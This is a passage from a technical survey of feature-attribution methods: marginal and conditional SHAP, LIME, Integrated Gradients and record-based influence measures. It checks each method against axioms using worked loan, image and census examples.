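The term "SHAP values" can refer to either conditional or marginal scores, so it doesn't identify which one was computed. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations but, as Janzing and colleagues point out, approximate these with marginal ones by assuming that features are independent. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes the marginal version as the one implemented in TreeSHAP, the software for models built from decision trees, while *Computing Conditional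 Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard.

### One axiom, two games

For example, a lender might accept anyone with a high credit score or a large bank balance. Its model is f = x₁ OR x₂, where x₁ = 1 means high credit and x₂ = 1 means a large balance. We assume that all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with high credit and a small balance, (1, 0), is accepted. She would have been rejected if her credit score had been low, but changing her balance would not have changed the decision. So her only but-for cause is {Credit}, and Bank is null.

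For marginal SHAP, three quarters of all applicants are accepted, so v(∅) = 3/4. Fixing Credit guarantees acceptance, so v({Credit}) = 1. Fixing her small balance leaves acceptance to a random credit score, so v({Bank}) = 1/2. With both fixed, v = 1. Averaging over the two orders,

Credit: ½[(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1/2)] = 3/8

Bank: ½[(1/2 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = −1/8.

SHAP violates the null feature axiom here, as Biradar and colleagues say it does, even though the Shapley value always satisfies the dummy axiom and Viswanathan and Zick call the two axioms equivalent. These claims are all correct because they concern different games. In the simple game of but-for causes, adding Bank never changes the value of a set, so Bank is both null and a dummy. In SHAP's game, fixing Bank first lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, so Bank is not a dummy and the dummy axiom does not require its score to be zero.

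We can see where the −1/8 comes from by comparing the applicant with each of the four possible baselines.

| Baseline's credit and balance | Baseline's decision | Credit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, small | rejected | 1 | 0 |
| low, large | accepted | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| high, small | accepted | 0 | 0 |
| high, large | accepted | 0 | 0 |
| average | | 3/8 | −1/8 |

Bank's negative score comes entirely from the second row, the person who got the loan because of her balance. Our applicant lacks that advantage and makes up for it with her credit score. The negative score is sensible to report if the question is why our applicant's outcome differs from other people's, but it is misleading if she wants to know what could have lost her the loan.

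Janzing and colleagues take the first question as SHAP's purpose and defend it against an example. In the example, f = x₁ + x₂, and each feature is either 1 or 2, with the value 2 having probability p for x₁ and q for x₂. At the input (2, 2), SHAP gives the features 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a violation of symmetry because the function treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value is farther from its mean and so contributes more to an unusual output, and that a feature exactly at its mean contributes nothing to the deviation. They find such explanations particularly useful for outliers.

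### How often irrelevant features score

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue against SHAP in general because its scores can conflict with but-for causes. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some but-for cause, and expect a sound score to be nonzero for relevant features and zero for all others.

One of their classifiers has three yes-or-no features. Its output equals feature 2 when feature 1 is on, and feature 3 when feature 1 is off. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and changing either feature 1 or feature 2 alone would flip it. Feature 3 is irrelevant but scores 1/8. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and the but-for causes are {2} and {1, 3}. Features 1 and 3 are now both relevant and appear only in the cause {1, 3}, but feature 1 scores 0 and feature 3 scores 1/8.

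*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a worse case. Its decision tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is off and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is on, and 0 otherwise. When all four are off, the output is 0, and switching on feature 2, 3 or 4 alone flips it. Those three features score −0.12 each. Feature 1 has the largest absolute score, 0.17, even though it is the only feature that cannot help to flip the decision.

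A defender of SHAP could argue that in this example and in the lender's OR rule, the irrelevant feature's score has the opposite sign to the decision, and that the feature's value still matters. If feature 1 of the tree were on, none of the other three could flip the output alone. Likewise, if our applicant had a large balance, she would still have got the loan without her credit score. The irrelevant feature's present value makes the decision easier to overturn, and SHAP counts that as evidence against the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reading because feature 1 plays no part either in fixing the output at 0 or in changing it. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign, so users cannot rely on the sign to decide which features to disregard.

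They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, at all sixteen inputs each.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases among 1,048,544 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% | 1,664 |

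Scores are compared by absolute size. The percentages of functions overstate how often a single decision is affected, because a function is counted if even one of its sixteen inputs is bad. An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in about a tenth of the decisions and ranks first in about one in 630. Most of these functions also don't resemble a trained model. Still, the first problem affects about three quarters of the decisions.

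Approximating Shapley values adds further errors. On 3,200 decisions from six public datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the feature ranking from the SHAP software with the ranking from exact Shapley values. The software ordered every pair of features correctly for only 113 of the decisions.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the definition of SHAP under attack is the well-established one from Lundberg and Lee, although critics of the attack can point to others. Switching between marginal and conditional averages would not change the scores in these examples, because all the inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the two averages are equal.

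Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that a different value function can repair the score while keeping it fast to compute. For a class of logical circuits called d-DNNFs, one can compute exact SHAP scores in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. But deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits. If a repaired score were zero for exactly the irrelevant features and could still be computed in polynomial time, one could use it to decide relevance in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP.

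This argument rules out only a fast repair for those circuits. The Shapley-Shubik index, which is itself a Shapley value, gives zero to every irrelevant feature and to no others. The fault therefore lies in averaging the output, and it goes too far to call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". Huang and Marques-Silva have themselves since helped develop Shapley scores based on other games.

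### A feature that the model never reads

Marginal SHAP gives zero to any feature that the model ignores for every applicant, because redrawing such a feature never changes the output. Conditional SHAP can give such a feature a nonzero score.

Suppose that two credit reports on an applicant, x₁ and x₂, always agree, and that good (1) and bad (0) reports are equally common. The lender reads only the first report, so f = x₁ and the average output is 1/2. Consider an applicant with two good reports, (1, 1). Under the conditional rule, fixing either report determines the other, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and each report scores 0.25. Under the marginal rule, fixing the second report leaves the distribution of the first unchanged, so v({2}) stays at 1/2. The first report then scores 0.5 and the second scores 0. Janzing and colleagues use essentially this example, and they resolve the apparent contradiction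 with the dummy axiom in the same way as for the OR rule. The second report is a dummy for f but not in the conditional game, and they argue that users care about f.

The same leakage occurs with partial correlation. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works it out for a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of the first feature is

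β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but the score is still ρβ₂x₁/2.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in practice with records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model predicted the progress of the disease using only three of ten features, yet conditional SHAP, computed from the training records, gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is also enough to make all ten features score the same. If no other record shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing any one feature leaves only the patient's own record to average over. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal score. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

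They also claim that conditional SHAP violates linearity, under which a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each, but linearity holds as long as the list of features stays the same. In their example, f₁ = y² and f₂ = x, and at (5, 5) the feature y scores 22.5 for f₁, 0 for f₂ and 13.25 for f₁ + f₂. These scores leave x off the list of features for f₁. When both features are listed for both models, y scores 11.25 for f₁ and 2 for f₂, which add up to 13.25. The example is therefore another case where conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature that the model ignores.

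### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases. Janzing and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi, and Rozenfeld favour drawing the other features independently of the fixed ones, which gives marginal scores. Frye and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping to realistic combinations, which means conditioning on the fixed features. In the same year, Chen and colleagues proposed using both, describing marginal scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data".

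Janzing and colleagues make the causal argument for the marginal version. They show that the marginal average equals the expected output after an intervention on the program's inputs, whatever the causal relations among the applicants' real characteristics. By contrast, conditioning on the inputs in S can change the distribution of the inputs outside S. Rozenfeld shows that, with two features, conditional scores are the average of two causal analyses, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. He concludes that the method treats correlation as causation. *Causal Shapley Values*, a method from 2020, instead uses causal relationships supplied by the user.

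An auditor who relies on conditional scores can accuse the moving company of using gender when its software uses only lifting ability. Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated.

The marginal version also has a serious flaw, because it depends on the model's outputs for people who do not exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of a dataset that records age and whether someone holds a driver's licence, where independent draws produce licensed drivers too young to have a licence. This dependence can badly distort scores. If the lender's model f = x₁ is replaced with h = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), every real applicant still gets the same output, because the two agencies always agree. For the applicant with two good reports, conditional SHAP gives both reports 0.25 under either model. Marginal SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0 under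 f, but 5.5 and −5 under h. These scores describe h correctly as a formula, but they describe behaviour that no applicant will ever encounter. A developer can exploit the dependence on nonexistent people to hide a bias.

But-for causes face the same dilemma. If every input is permitted, the applicant's only cause under f is the first report, in line with marginal SHAP. If the set of feasible changes contains only inputs on which the agencies agree, neither report can change alone, so the but-for cause is {1, 2} and the second report gets a responsibility of 1/2 although the lender never reads it. With perfectly correlated features, restricting the feasible set to realistic inputs therefore has the same drawback as conditioning.

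The marginal version seems the better of the two for an applicant or auditor who wants to know what the program uses, provided that the model behaves sensibly on the unusual inputs. Rozenfeld considers its problems practical, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, and expects that users can often reduce them. That is less reassuring when the developer has a reason to make the model misbehave on those inputs.

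### LIME's neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates inputs near the point of interest, observes the black box's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one. Inputs closer to the point get more weight in the fit, so the coefficients, which are the scores, depend on how closeness is defined.

The OR lender shows how much the weights affect the scores. Suppose we fit a linear model to all four inputs by weighted least squares, giving the applicant's own input (1, 0) a weight of 1 and halving the weight for each feature that differs from hers. Keeping her credit score then gets a score of 2/3, and keeping her balance gets −1/3. With equal weights, the scores are 1/2 and −1/2. They approach 1 and 0 as the weight of the input that differs in both features approaches zero.

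LIME gives the null feature a score of zero only with the narrowest neighbourhood. But with that neighbourhood, it would also give zero to all four features of the rejected applicant from the original example. Her but-for causes are all pairs, so LIME would sample only rejections. No width works for both applicants, and neither could tell from the scores which width the analyst had used.

The fitted line also need not pass through the decision it explains. In the first of the three fits, the predicted output for the applicant is 8/9, though she was accepted and her actual output is 1. This is the violation of local accuracy that Lundberg and Lee had in mind. Their KernelSHAP removes it by fitting a linear model to SHAP's value function, with the weight

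(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

for each set of s features, where C(n, s) is the number of such sets. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to be exact there, and the coefficients are then the Shapley values. LIME's defenders can reply that an approximation to the model's behaviour in a region has no duty to match it at one point.

LIME also often replaces the original features with simplified ones, such as whether a patch of an image is visible or whether a number falls in the same band as the applicant's. Suppose an analyst puts everyone under 25 in one age band. The original lender accepts applicants under 20 who want an education loan, so for our 22-year-old, {Age, Purpose} is a but-for cause. In the simplified version, a 19-year-old counts as the same age as her. Some accepted inputs will then appear to differ from hers only in Purpose, and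 Purpose will get credit for a change that also required a different age.

Biradar and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of both LIME and SHAP to their use of a small fraction of the possible inputs. Larger samples would make LIME's coefficients more stable from run to run, but they would not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be or which simplified features to use. One can also judge LIME by axioms written for scores that use only a dataset, and these axioms have different requirements.

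### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Developers usually compute it from a neural network's internals, which black-box access doesn't provide. Gradient methods also need a smooth output. The lender's yes-or-no rules have a slope of zero everywhere except at the thresholds, so a gradient method has to explain a continuous score behind the decision.

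The two axioms that matter most here are sensitivity and implementation invariance. *Sensitivity*, as Sarpong and Commey define it, requires a nonzero score for a feature that changes the prediction. Janzing and colleagues use the same word for the dummy axiom for the model, which requires a score of zero for a feature that f does not depend on. *Implementation invariance* requires the same scores for any two models that give the same output for every input.

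The plain gradient violates the first kind of sensitivity. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, so it is still 1 at the input x = 2. Since x is the only feature, it must be responsible for the increase, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

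*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The method also satisfies *completeness*, the form of efficiency in which the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

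Some other methods for neural networks pass credit backwards layer by layer, which can violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP that applies the Shapley value separately at each layer. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros. If it computes x₁x₂ first, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x₂x₃ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value of the whole function gives each feature 1/3. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it depends only on f and its slopes, and so does any score computed only from a black box's outputs.

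According to the theory Janzing and colleagues report, any method that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom for the model, implementation invariance and linearity must be a weighted average of methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that also treats symmetric features alike. Averages over several paths can also treat them alike, and the Shapley value with a single baseline is one such average. It switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, averaging over every order, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together.

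Sundararajan and Najmi use further axioms to distinguish the baseline Shapley value from Integrated Gradients. Both methods satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom for the model and invariance to units of measurement. Among methods that satisfy these four axioms, only the baseline Shapley value also has *demand monotonicity*, which means that if raising a feature's value never lowers the output, it never lowers the feature's score either. Integrated Gradients is the only one that has *proportionality*, under which features that affect the output only through their sum share the credit in proportion to their values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, which have the same five-to-one ratio as the feature values, while the baseline Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

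If the model instead outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂, Integrated Gradients at the same two points attributes the whole output of 1 to x₂, because x₂ is the smaller value all along the path. Sundararajan and Najmi report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their definition gives 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed.

For smooth outputs, the plain gradient gives a null feature a score of zero, because the output has zero slope with respect to a feature that cannot change it. Integrated Gradients can give such a feature a nonzero score. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a smooth version of the OR rule. At (1, 0), its plain gradient is 1 for Credit and 0 for Bank. With the baseline (0, 1), Integrated Gradients gives Credit 1/2 and Bank −1/2, as the baseline Shapley value does. The bank balance makes no difference to this applicant,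 but it gets a nonzero score because the path from the baseline passes through inputs where it does matter.

In the following table, each violation refers to an example above, and the reply is the best available defence of the method.

| Method | Axiom | Violation | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, QII | null feature | OR rule: Bank scores −1/8 in SHAP, though no but-for cause contains it | The score explains a departure from the average, and Bank is not a dummy in that game |
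| Marginal SHAP | same scores for models that agree on all real inputs | f and h: 0.5 and 0 against 5.5 and −5 | The models differ as programs, and the score describes the program |
| Conditional SHAP | dummy axiom for the model | unread credit report scores 0.25 | The report carries information about the output |
| Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients | null feature | OR rule with baseline (0, 1): Bank scores −1/2 | The user can choose a baseline that fits the question |
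| LIME | local accuracy | OR rule: fitted output is 8/9 instead of 1 | The fit describes a region, not one decision |
| LIME | null feature | OR rule: Bank scores −1/3 | A narrower neighbourhood brings the score close to zero |
| Plain gradient | sensitivity | 1 − ReLU(1 − x): score is 0 at x = 2 | The gradient measures the effect of small changes only |
| Deep SHAP | implementation invariance, symmetry | x₁x₂x₃: scores depend on the order of multiplication | Working layer by layer is a fast approximation |

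## What if only a record of past decisions is available?

Most of the scores so far require running the model on chosen inputs. A journalist who obtains a lender's files cannot do that. The files list past applicants and the decision each received, but the lender may refuse to run its model for outsiders, or may have replaced it years ago. The journalist can compare one applicant with another, but cannot change an applicant's age and see whether the decision changes.

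In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) wrote axioms for this setting, to score how much each feature matters across a whole set of records rather than for one applicant. The first axioms they considered rule out every useful score.

### Axioms that force every score to zero

*Symmetry* requires that scores stay the same when we rename the features or a feature's values, for instance by swapping the words "high" and "low" for credit. The *dummy* axiom gives a feature a score of zero if no two records that differ only in that feature have different decisions. *Additivity* requires that if we add two sets of decisions on the same records, record by record, their scores add up too.

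Suppose Credit is high or low, Bank is large or small, and the files contain one applicant for each of the four combinations. Write 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Let c be Credit's score for a lender that accepts only the applicant with high credit and a large balance. A second lender accepts only the applicant with low credit and a large balance. Swapping "high" and "low" turns one lender's decisions into the other's, so by symmetry Credit also scores c for the second lender. The sum of their decisions is the policy of accepting everyone with a large balance. Credit doesn't affect that policy, so its score must be 0 by the dummy axiom and 2c by additivity, which means c = 0.

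The argument works for any number of features and values, as long as the files contain every combination. Renaming values can turn any dataset with a single acceptance into any other, so a feature has the same score c in all of them. If the feature has k values, adding up the k single-acceptance datasets that agree on everything else gives a dataset in which the feature is a dummy, so kc = 0. Every set of decisions is a sum of single acceptances, so by additivity every score is zero.

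The Shapley value satisfies similar axioms without being zero because a game treats a player's presence and absence differently. It measures what a player adds by joining, without combining this with what is lost when the player leaves. If we can rename a feature's values freely, we can't treat one direction of change differently from the other. Changing credit from low to high turns a rejection into an acceptance, the reverse change does the opposite, and the two effects cancel in an additive score.

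One alternative is to score values instead of features. Suppose a lender accepts only applicants with high credit and a large balance. Giving everyone high credit would raise the share of acceptances from 1/4 to 1/2, so high credit scores 0.25. Giving everyone low credit would reduce the share to zero, so low credit scores −0.25. Datta and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, this is the only score that satisfies versions of the same axioms written for values.

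### Counting pairs that differ in one feature

Their main solution keeps one score per feature and replaces additivity with the *disjoint union* axiom. Hold the accepted records fixed and split the rejected ones into two piles. The feature's scores with each pile must add up to its score with all the rejected records. The same must hold if we split the accepted records instead. Together with symmetry and the dummy axiom, this determines the score up to a constant:

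χᵢ = Σ |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|, summed over all records a and all values b for which (a₋ᵢ, b) is also on record.

Here v(a) is the decision on record a, and (a₋ᵢ, b) is the same record with feature i changed to b. The formula counts the pairs of records that differ only in feature i and have different decisions, and it counts each pair twice.

To prove uniqueness, we sort the records into groups whose members agree on everything except feature i. The disjoint union axiom lets us write the score as a sum of terms, each comparing the accepted records of one group with the rejected records of the same or another group. If the two groups are different, no accepted record differs from a rejected one in feature i alone, so the term is zero by the dummy axiom. Within a single group of w accepted and l rejected applicants, the term depends only on w and l by symmetry, and it is proportional to each by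 disjoint union. The term is therefore a constant times w × l, the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected applicant.

The count is proportional to the Banzhaf index if every feature has two values, the files contain every combination of values, and the decisions form a simple game. For linear models whose features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the count also ranks features by the size of their weights.

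A drawback of the count is that it depends on how finely the files record each feature. Suppose a lender requires high credit and a balance in the top half of the range. If the files record balances in two bands, Credit and Bank have one pair each. With ten bands, Credit has 5 pairs and Bank has 25, though the policy is the same. The count also depends on where the threshold lies. If the balance alone decides and the top five of ten bands pass, Bank has 50 pairs, 25 at each level of credit. If only the top band passes, Bank has 18 pairs, although the balance alone still determines every decision.

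Datta and colleagues tried the measure on Google's advertisements. They simulated users with twelve profiles, covering every combination of two genders, three age ranges and two languages. Over 100 rounds, 1,200 fresh browsers loaded a BBC news page and collected 32,451 advertisements. The researchers kept the 55 advertisements that had appeared more than 100 times, and measured the distance between the mixes of advertisements that two profiles saw instead of the difference between two yes-or-no decisions. Language scored 0.141, gender 0.124 and age 0.120, so no setting had much more influence than the others. For single advertisements, the highest score was 0.167, for the effect of language on a Spanish-language advertisement that only users with Spanish settings saw. The average score for language across single advertisements was 0.033.

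The researchers call these results illustrative rather than informative. The test also didn't involve the problem it was meant to address, which is having only a record of past decisions. The researchers chose the profiles themselves and gave them to browsers at random, so they were experimenting on Google's system.

An ordinary file may contain no two people who differ in exactly one feature, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, encountered this problem with 12,156 photographs of faces in which every pixel was a feature. No two photographs differed in exactly one pixel, so every pixel scored zero. The dummy axiom causes this by treating a feature untested in the records as one that has no influence.

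### Monotone influence measures

Sliwinski and colleagues therefore designed a score that also compares records differing in many features. It explains one decision at a time. The features must be numbers, or at least have a natural order, and each record has the label + or −. A positive score for a feature means that, near the point of interest, higher values of the feature tend to go with the point's own label. They propose six axioms:

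1. *Shift invariance*: adding the same amounts to every record leaves the scores unchanged.
2. *Rotation faithfulness*: if we rotate or reflect the whole dataset, the list of scores, treated as an arrow, rotates or reflects with it.
3. *Continuity*: moving the records slightly changes the scores only slightly.
4. *Flip invariance*: swapping + and − on every record leaves the scores unchanged.
5. *Monotonicity*: adding a record with a higher value of the feature never lowers its score if the record has the same label as the point of interest, and never raises it if the label is different.
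6. *Non-bias*: if coin tosses decide all the other labels, every feature's expected score is zero.

The scores that satisfy these axioms are the *monotone influence measures*:

φ(x) = Σ (y − x) · α(‖y − x‖) · s(x, y), summed over all records y other than x.

The distance between the two records is ‖y − x‖, and α is a non-negative weight that depends on this distance. The factor s is 1 if the labels match and −1 otherwise. Each record therefore shifts the vector of scores towards itself if its label matches, and away from itself if not.

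The main step in the proof shows that adding a record y can move the arrow only along the line between x and y. If the arrow moved in any other direction, we could rotate the data so that y had a higher value of some feature while that feature's score moved the wrong way, violating monotonicity. Shift invariance and rotation faithfulness imply that the size of the movement depends only on the distance between x and y and whether their labels match. Flip invariance and non-bias imply that a record with a matching label pulls the arrow as strongly as one with a different label pushes it. An induction then adds up the effects of all the records.

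For example, take a single feature and a point of interest at 0 with the label +. The other records are at 1, with the label +, and at 2, with the label −. If α is 1/d², where d is the distance, the score is

1 · 1 − 2 · ¼ = 0.5.

The score is 1 − 1 = 0 with α = 1/d and 1 − 2 = −1 with α = 1. The theorem allows all three weights, so the axioms do not determine whether the feature counts for or against the label.

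Sliwinski and colleagues suggest choosing α so that the arrow points, as nearly as possible, towards records with the same label and away from the others, with nearby records mattering more. A monotone influence measure does this best if α is the desired importance of a record divided by its distance d. In their tests, they let importance fall off as 1/d, which gives α = 1/d². Strictly speaking, this weight violates continuity. In the one-feature example, a + record at 0.01 would contribute 100 to the score, and moving it to −0.01 would change its contribution to −100, so a single record very close to the applicant's can outweigh all the others.

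The argument for monotonicity is that finding older applicants who were also rejected strengthens the claim that someone was rejected for old age. But those rejections are equally good evidence that the lender rejects everyone. If we change the label of the record at 2 from − to +, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, even though all three records now have the same label.

No choice of the weight α avoids this if we also require zero scores whenever all the labels match, as the 2015 dummy axiom does. With only two records, x and y, both labelled + and at distance d, the formula gives (y − x) · α(d), which is zero for every feature only if α(d) is zero. This must hold at every distance, so adding the dummy axiom to these six axioms forces every score for every dataset to be zero. Adding additivity to symmetry and the dummy axiom has the same result.

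### The Parzen measure and LIME

Baehrens and colleagues proposed the *Parzen measure* in 2010. It estimates the chance of each label at any point by averaging over the records, with more weight on nearby ones. A feature's score is the slope of this estimate at the point of interest. According to Sliwinski and colleagues, the measure satisfies the first four axioms but violates monotonicity and non-bias.

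Two small examples show both failures. Let the weight of a record at distance d be exp(−d²/2), and put the point of interest at 0 with the label +. If the only other record is at −1 with the label −, the score, which is the slope of the estimate at 0, is 0.235. Adding a + record at 0.1 should not lower the score, but the score falls to 0.188 because the estimate becomes flatter around 0. For non-bias, suppose instead that the only other record is at 1 and a fair coin flip decides its label. The slope is zero if the label is + and −0.235 if it is −, so the expected score is about −0.12 when it should be zero.

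Neither failure seems serious. The applicant with another accepted person right beside her is more safely inside the accepted region, so a small change should matter less. The measure violates non-bias here because it gives zero when all the labels match, but that is useful for finding what distinguishes acceptances from rejections. A monotone influence measure with α = 1/d² would score 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. These average to zero only because the feature gets a positive score even when the labels don't vary.

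Sliwinski and colleagues also say that LIME violates the first four axioms, because it converts the original features into simplified yes-or-no ones. Shift invariance fails because, if one simplified feature is "under 25", adding three years to everyone's age moves only some people across the boundary. Rotation and continuity fail for similar reasons. The violation of flip invariance is less clear, since the conversion doesn't change the labels, and swapping all the labels in a linear fit only reverses the signs of its coefficients. If we measure each score towards the applicant's own label, which is also swapped, the two reversals cancel. Without the conversion, LIME would differ from a monotone influence measure mainly in minimising squared prediction errors instead of looking for the best direction.

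### A test on faces

The face photographs were 48 by 48 pixel greyscale images, half of them happy and half sad. Sliwinski and colleagues scored all 2,304 pixels with a monotone influence measure, the Parzen measure and a version of LIME that used only the records. They then brightened or darkened each pixel according to its score, which should exaggerate the expression. For one happy face, the monotone influence measure highlighted a bright mouth with dark corners, and the person seemed to smile more widely in the altered picture. The Parzen measure gave similar results, while LIME's were more jagged. None of the three produced a meaningful explanation for a tilted face, probably because few of the other photographs resembled it.

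The test provides little evidence about which score is right. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, and chose the widths of the Parzen and LIME neighbourhoods after seeing the effects of several settings. The labels also describe the expressions in the photographs rather than a model's outputs, so there were no model decisions to check the scores against. If anything, the similarity between the Parzen measure and the monotone influence measure suggests that violating two of the six axioms makes little practical difference.

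### Years and dollars

Rotation faithfulness is much harder to defend for a loan application than for an image, whose pixels at least share a unit. Rotating the features of a loan application turns age and bank balance into mixtures of years and dollars. Yet the theorem needs this axiom, because monotonicity alone determines only the sign of a record's effect on each feature. Rotation faithfulness makes the effects proportional to the differences between the records. The published definition of the axiom is also too broad. It allows any matrix with determinant 1 or −1, including those that stretch one feature while shrinking another, and the formula does not hold under those transformations.

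The choice of units can even reverse a score. Our rejected applicant is 22 and has 50,000 in the bank. Suppose the files contain two other people who match her in purpose and credit score, a 24-year-old with 51,000 who was rejected and a 32-year-old with 51,000 who was accepted. With α = 1/d² and balances in thousands of dollars, Age scores

2/(2² + 1²) − 10/(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.30.

With balances in dollars, the 1² in each denominator becomes 1,000². The balance dominates both distances, so the two people are almost equally far away, and Age scores about −0.000008. Higher age was associated with rejection in one calculation and with acceptance in the other. An analyst can put all the features on a common scale first, but the axioms don't determine which scale to use.

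### Can a record show what caused a decision?

Computing these scores involves no interventions, but records can still establish some causal facts. Suppose the lender's model always gives the same output for the same input, has not changed, and uses only information in the files. If the files contain an accepted 19-year-old who wanted an education loan and otherwise matched our applicant, changing Age and Purpose together can flip her rejection. Likewise, for each accepted person in the files, the value function is 1 for the set of features in which that person differs from her. The clerk who found Alice's counterpart from Luxembourg used this reasoning. Under the same assumptions, each pair in the 2015 count is also sound evidence that the feature can change a decision by itself.

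Like any sample of outputs, records normally cannot prove that a set of features is sufficient, and they can make an insufficient set look sufficient. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, where the model outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on. If the only records are (0, 0) with output 0 and (0, 1) with output 1, the second feature alone appears to determine the output at (0, 0). But the unrecorded input (1, 0) has output 1, so the minimal sufficient set contains both features.

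They also prove that when explanations are sets of the applicant's own feature values, no method can always provide an explanation while also leaving out features that the records show to be unnecessary and avoiding contradictions between the explanations of different decisions. Four invented records are enough to show the conflict.

| Credit | Past default | Job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | no | no | accepted |
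| low | yes | yes | rejected |
| low | no | no | rejected |
| low | no | yes | accepted |

The only minimal explanation for the first acceptance is high credit, because the third applicant matches the first in everything else and was rejected. The only minimal explanation for the first rejection is the past default, because the fourth applicant matches that person in everything else and was accepted. Someone with high credit and a past default would have sufficient reasons for both decisions. One query to the model would show which decision that person gets, but the files don't contain this information. Avoiding such contradictions can require much longer explanations. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals, giving milk was enough to classify an antelope as a mammal, but an explanation that could not conflict with any other needed 14 of the 16 features.

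More basically, scores that rely on distant records cannot always show which feature caused a decision. Suppose one lender reads only the first of the two credit reports that always agree, and another reads only the second. Their files are identical, so any score computed from the files must be the same for both, although different features cause their decisions. In the QII paper, Datta and colleagues found nearly the same problem in practice when they trained models to predict income from census data, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 when gender was an input and 0.215 when it was not. QII, which requires running the model, fell from 0.036 to exactly zero.

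A monotone influence measure can go wrong in the same way. Sliwinski and colleagues applied one to 398,684 records from the Chicago Police Department, whose algorithm used eight attributes to rate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. For one person with a rating of 346, age had the largest score in absolute terms, at −66. The year of last contact with the police (45) and race (39) came next, although the algorithm used neither. The researchers say that confirming race is not an input requires black-box access. The Parzen measure would not have helped, since its scores pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94 (1 means the same direction).

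Some researchers want to credit features that the model does not take as input. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, recommend *cohort Shapley*, which defines v(S) as the average prediction among recorded people who resemble the person whose prediction is being explained on the features in S. They used it to study whether COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, treated Black defendants unfairly. They had its predictions but not the program, which had not used race as an input. A score of zero for race would have hidden the association they were looking for. Unlike marginal SHAP, the method does not rely on outputs for people who do not exist. However, the scores depend on how resemblance is defined, as *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) acknowledges. The same paper points out that one can replace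 the predictions with recorded outcomes, in which case the scores no longer describe the model.

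## What changes when the features cause one another?

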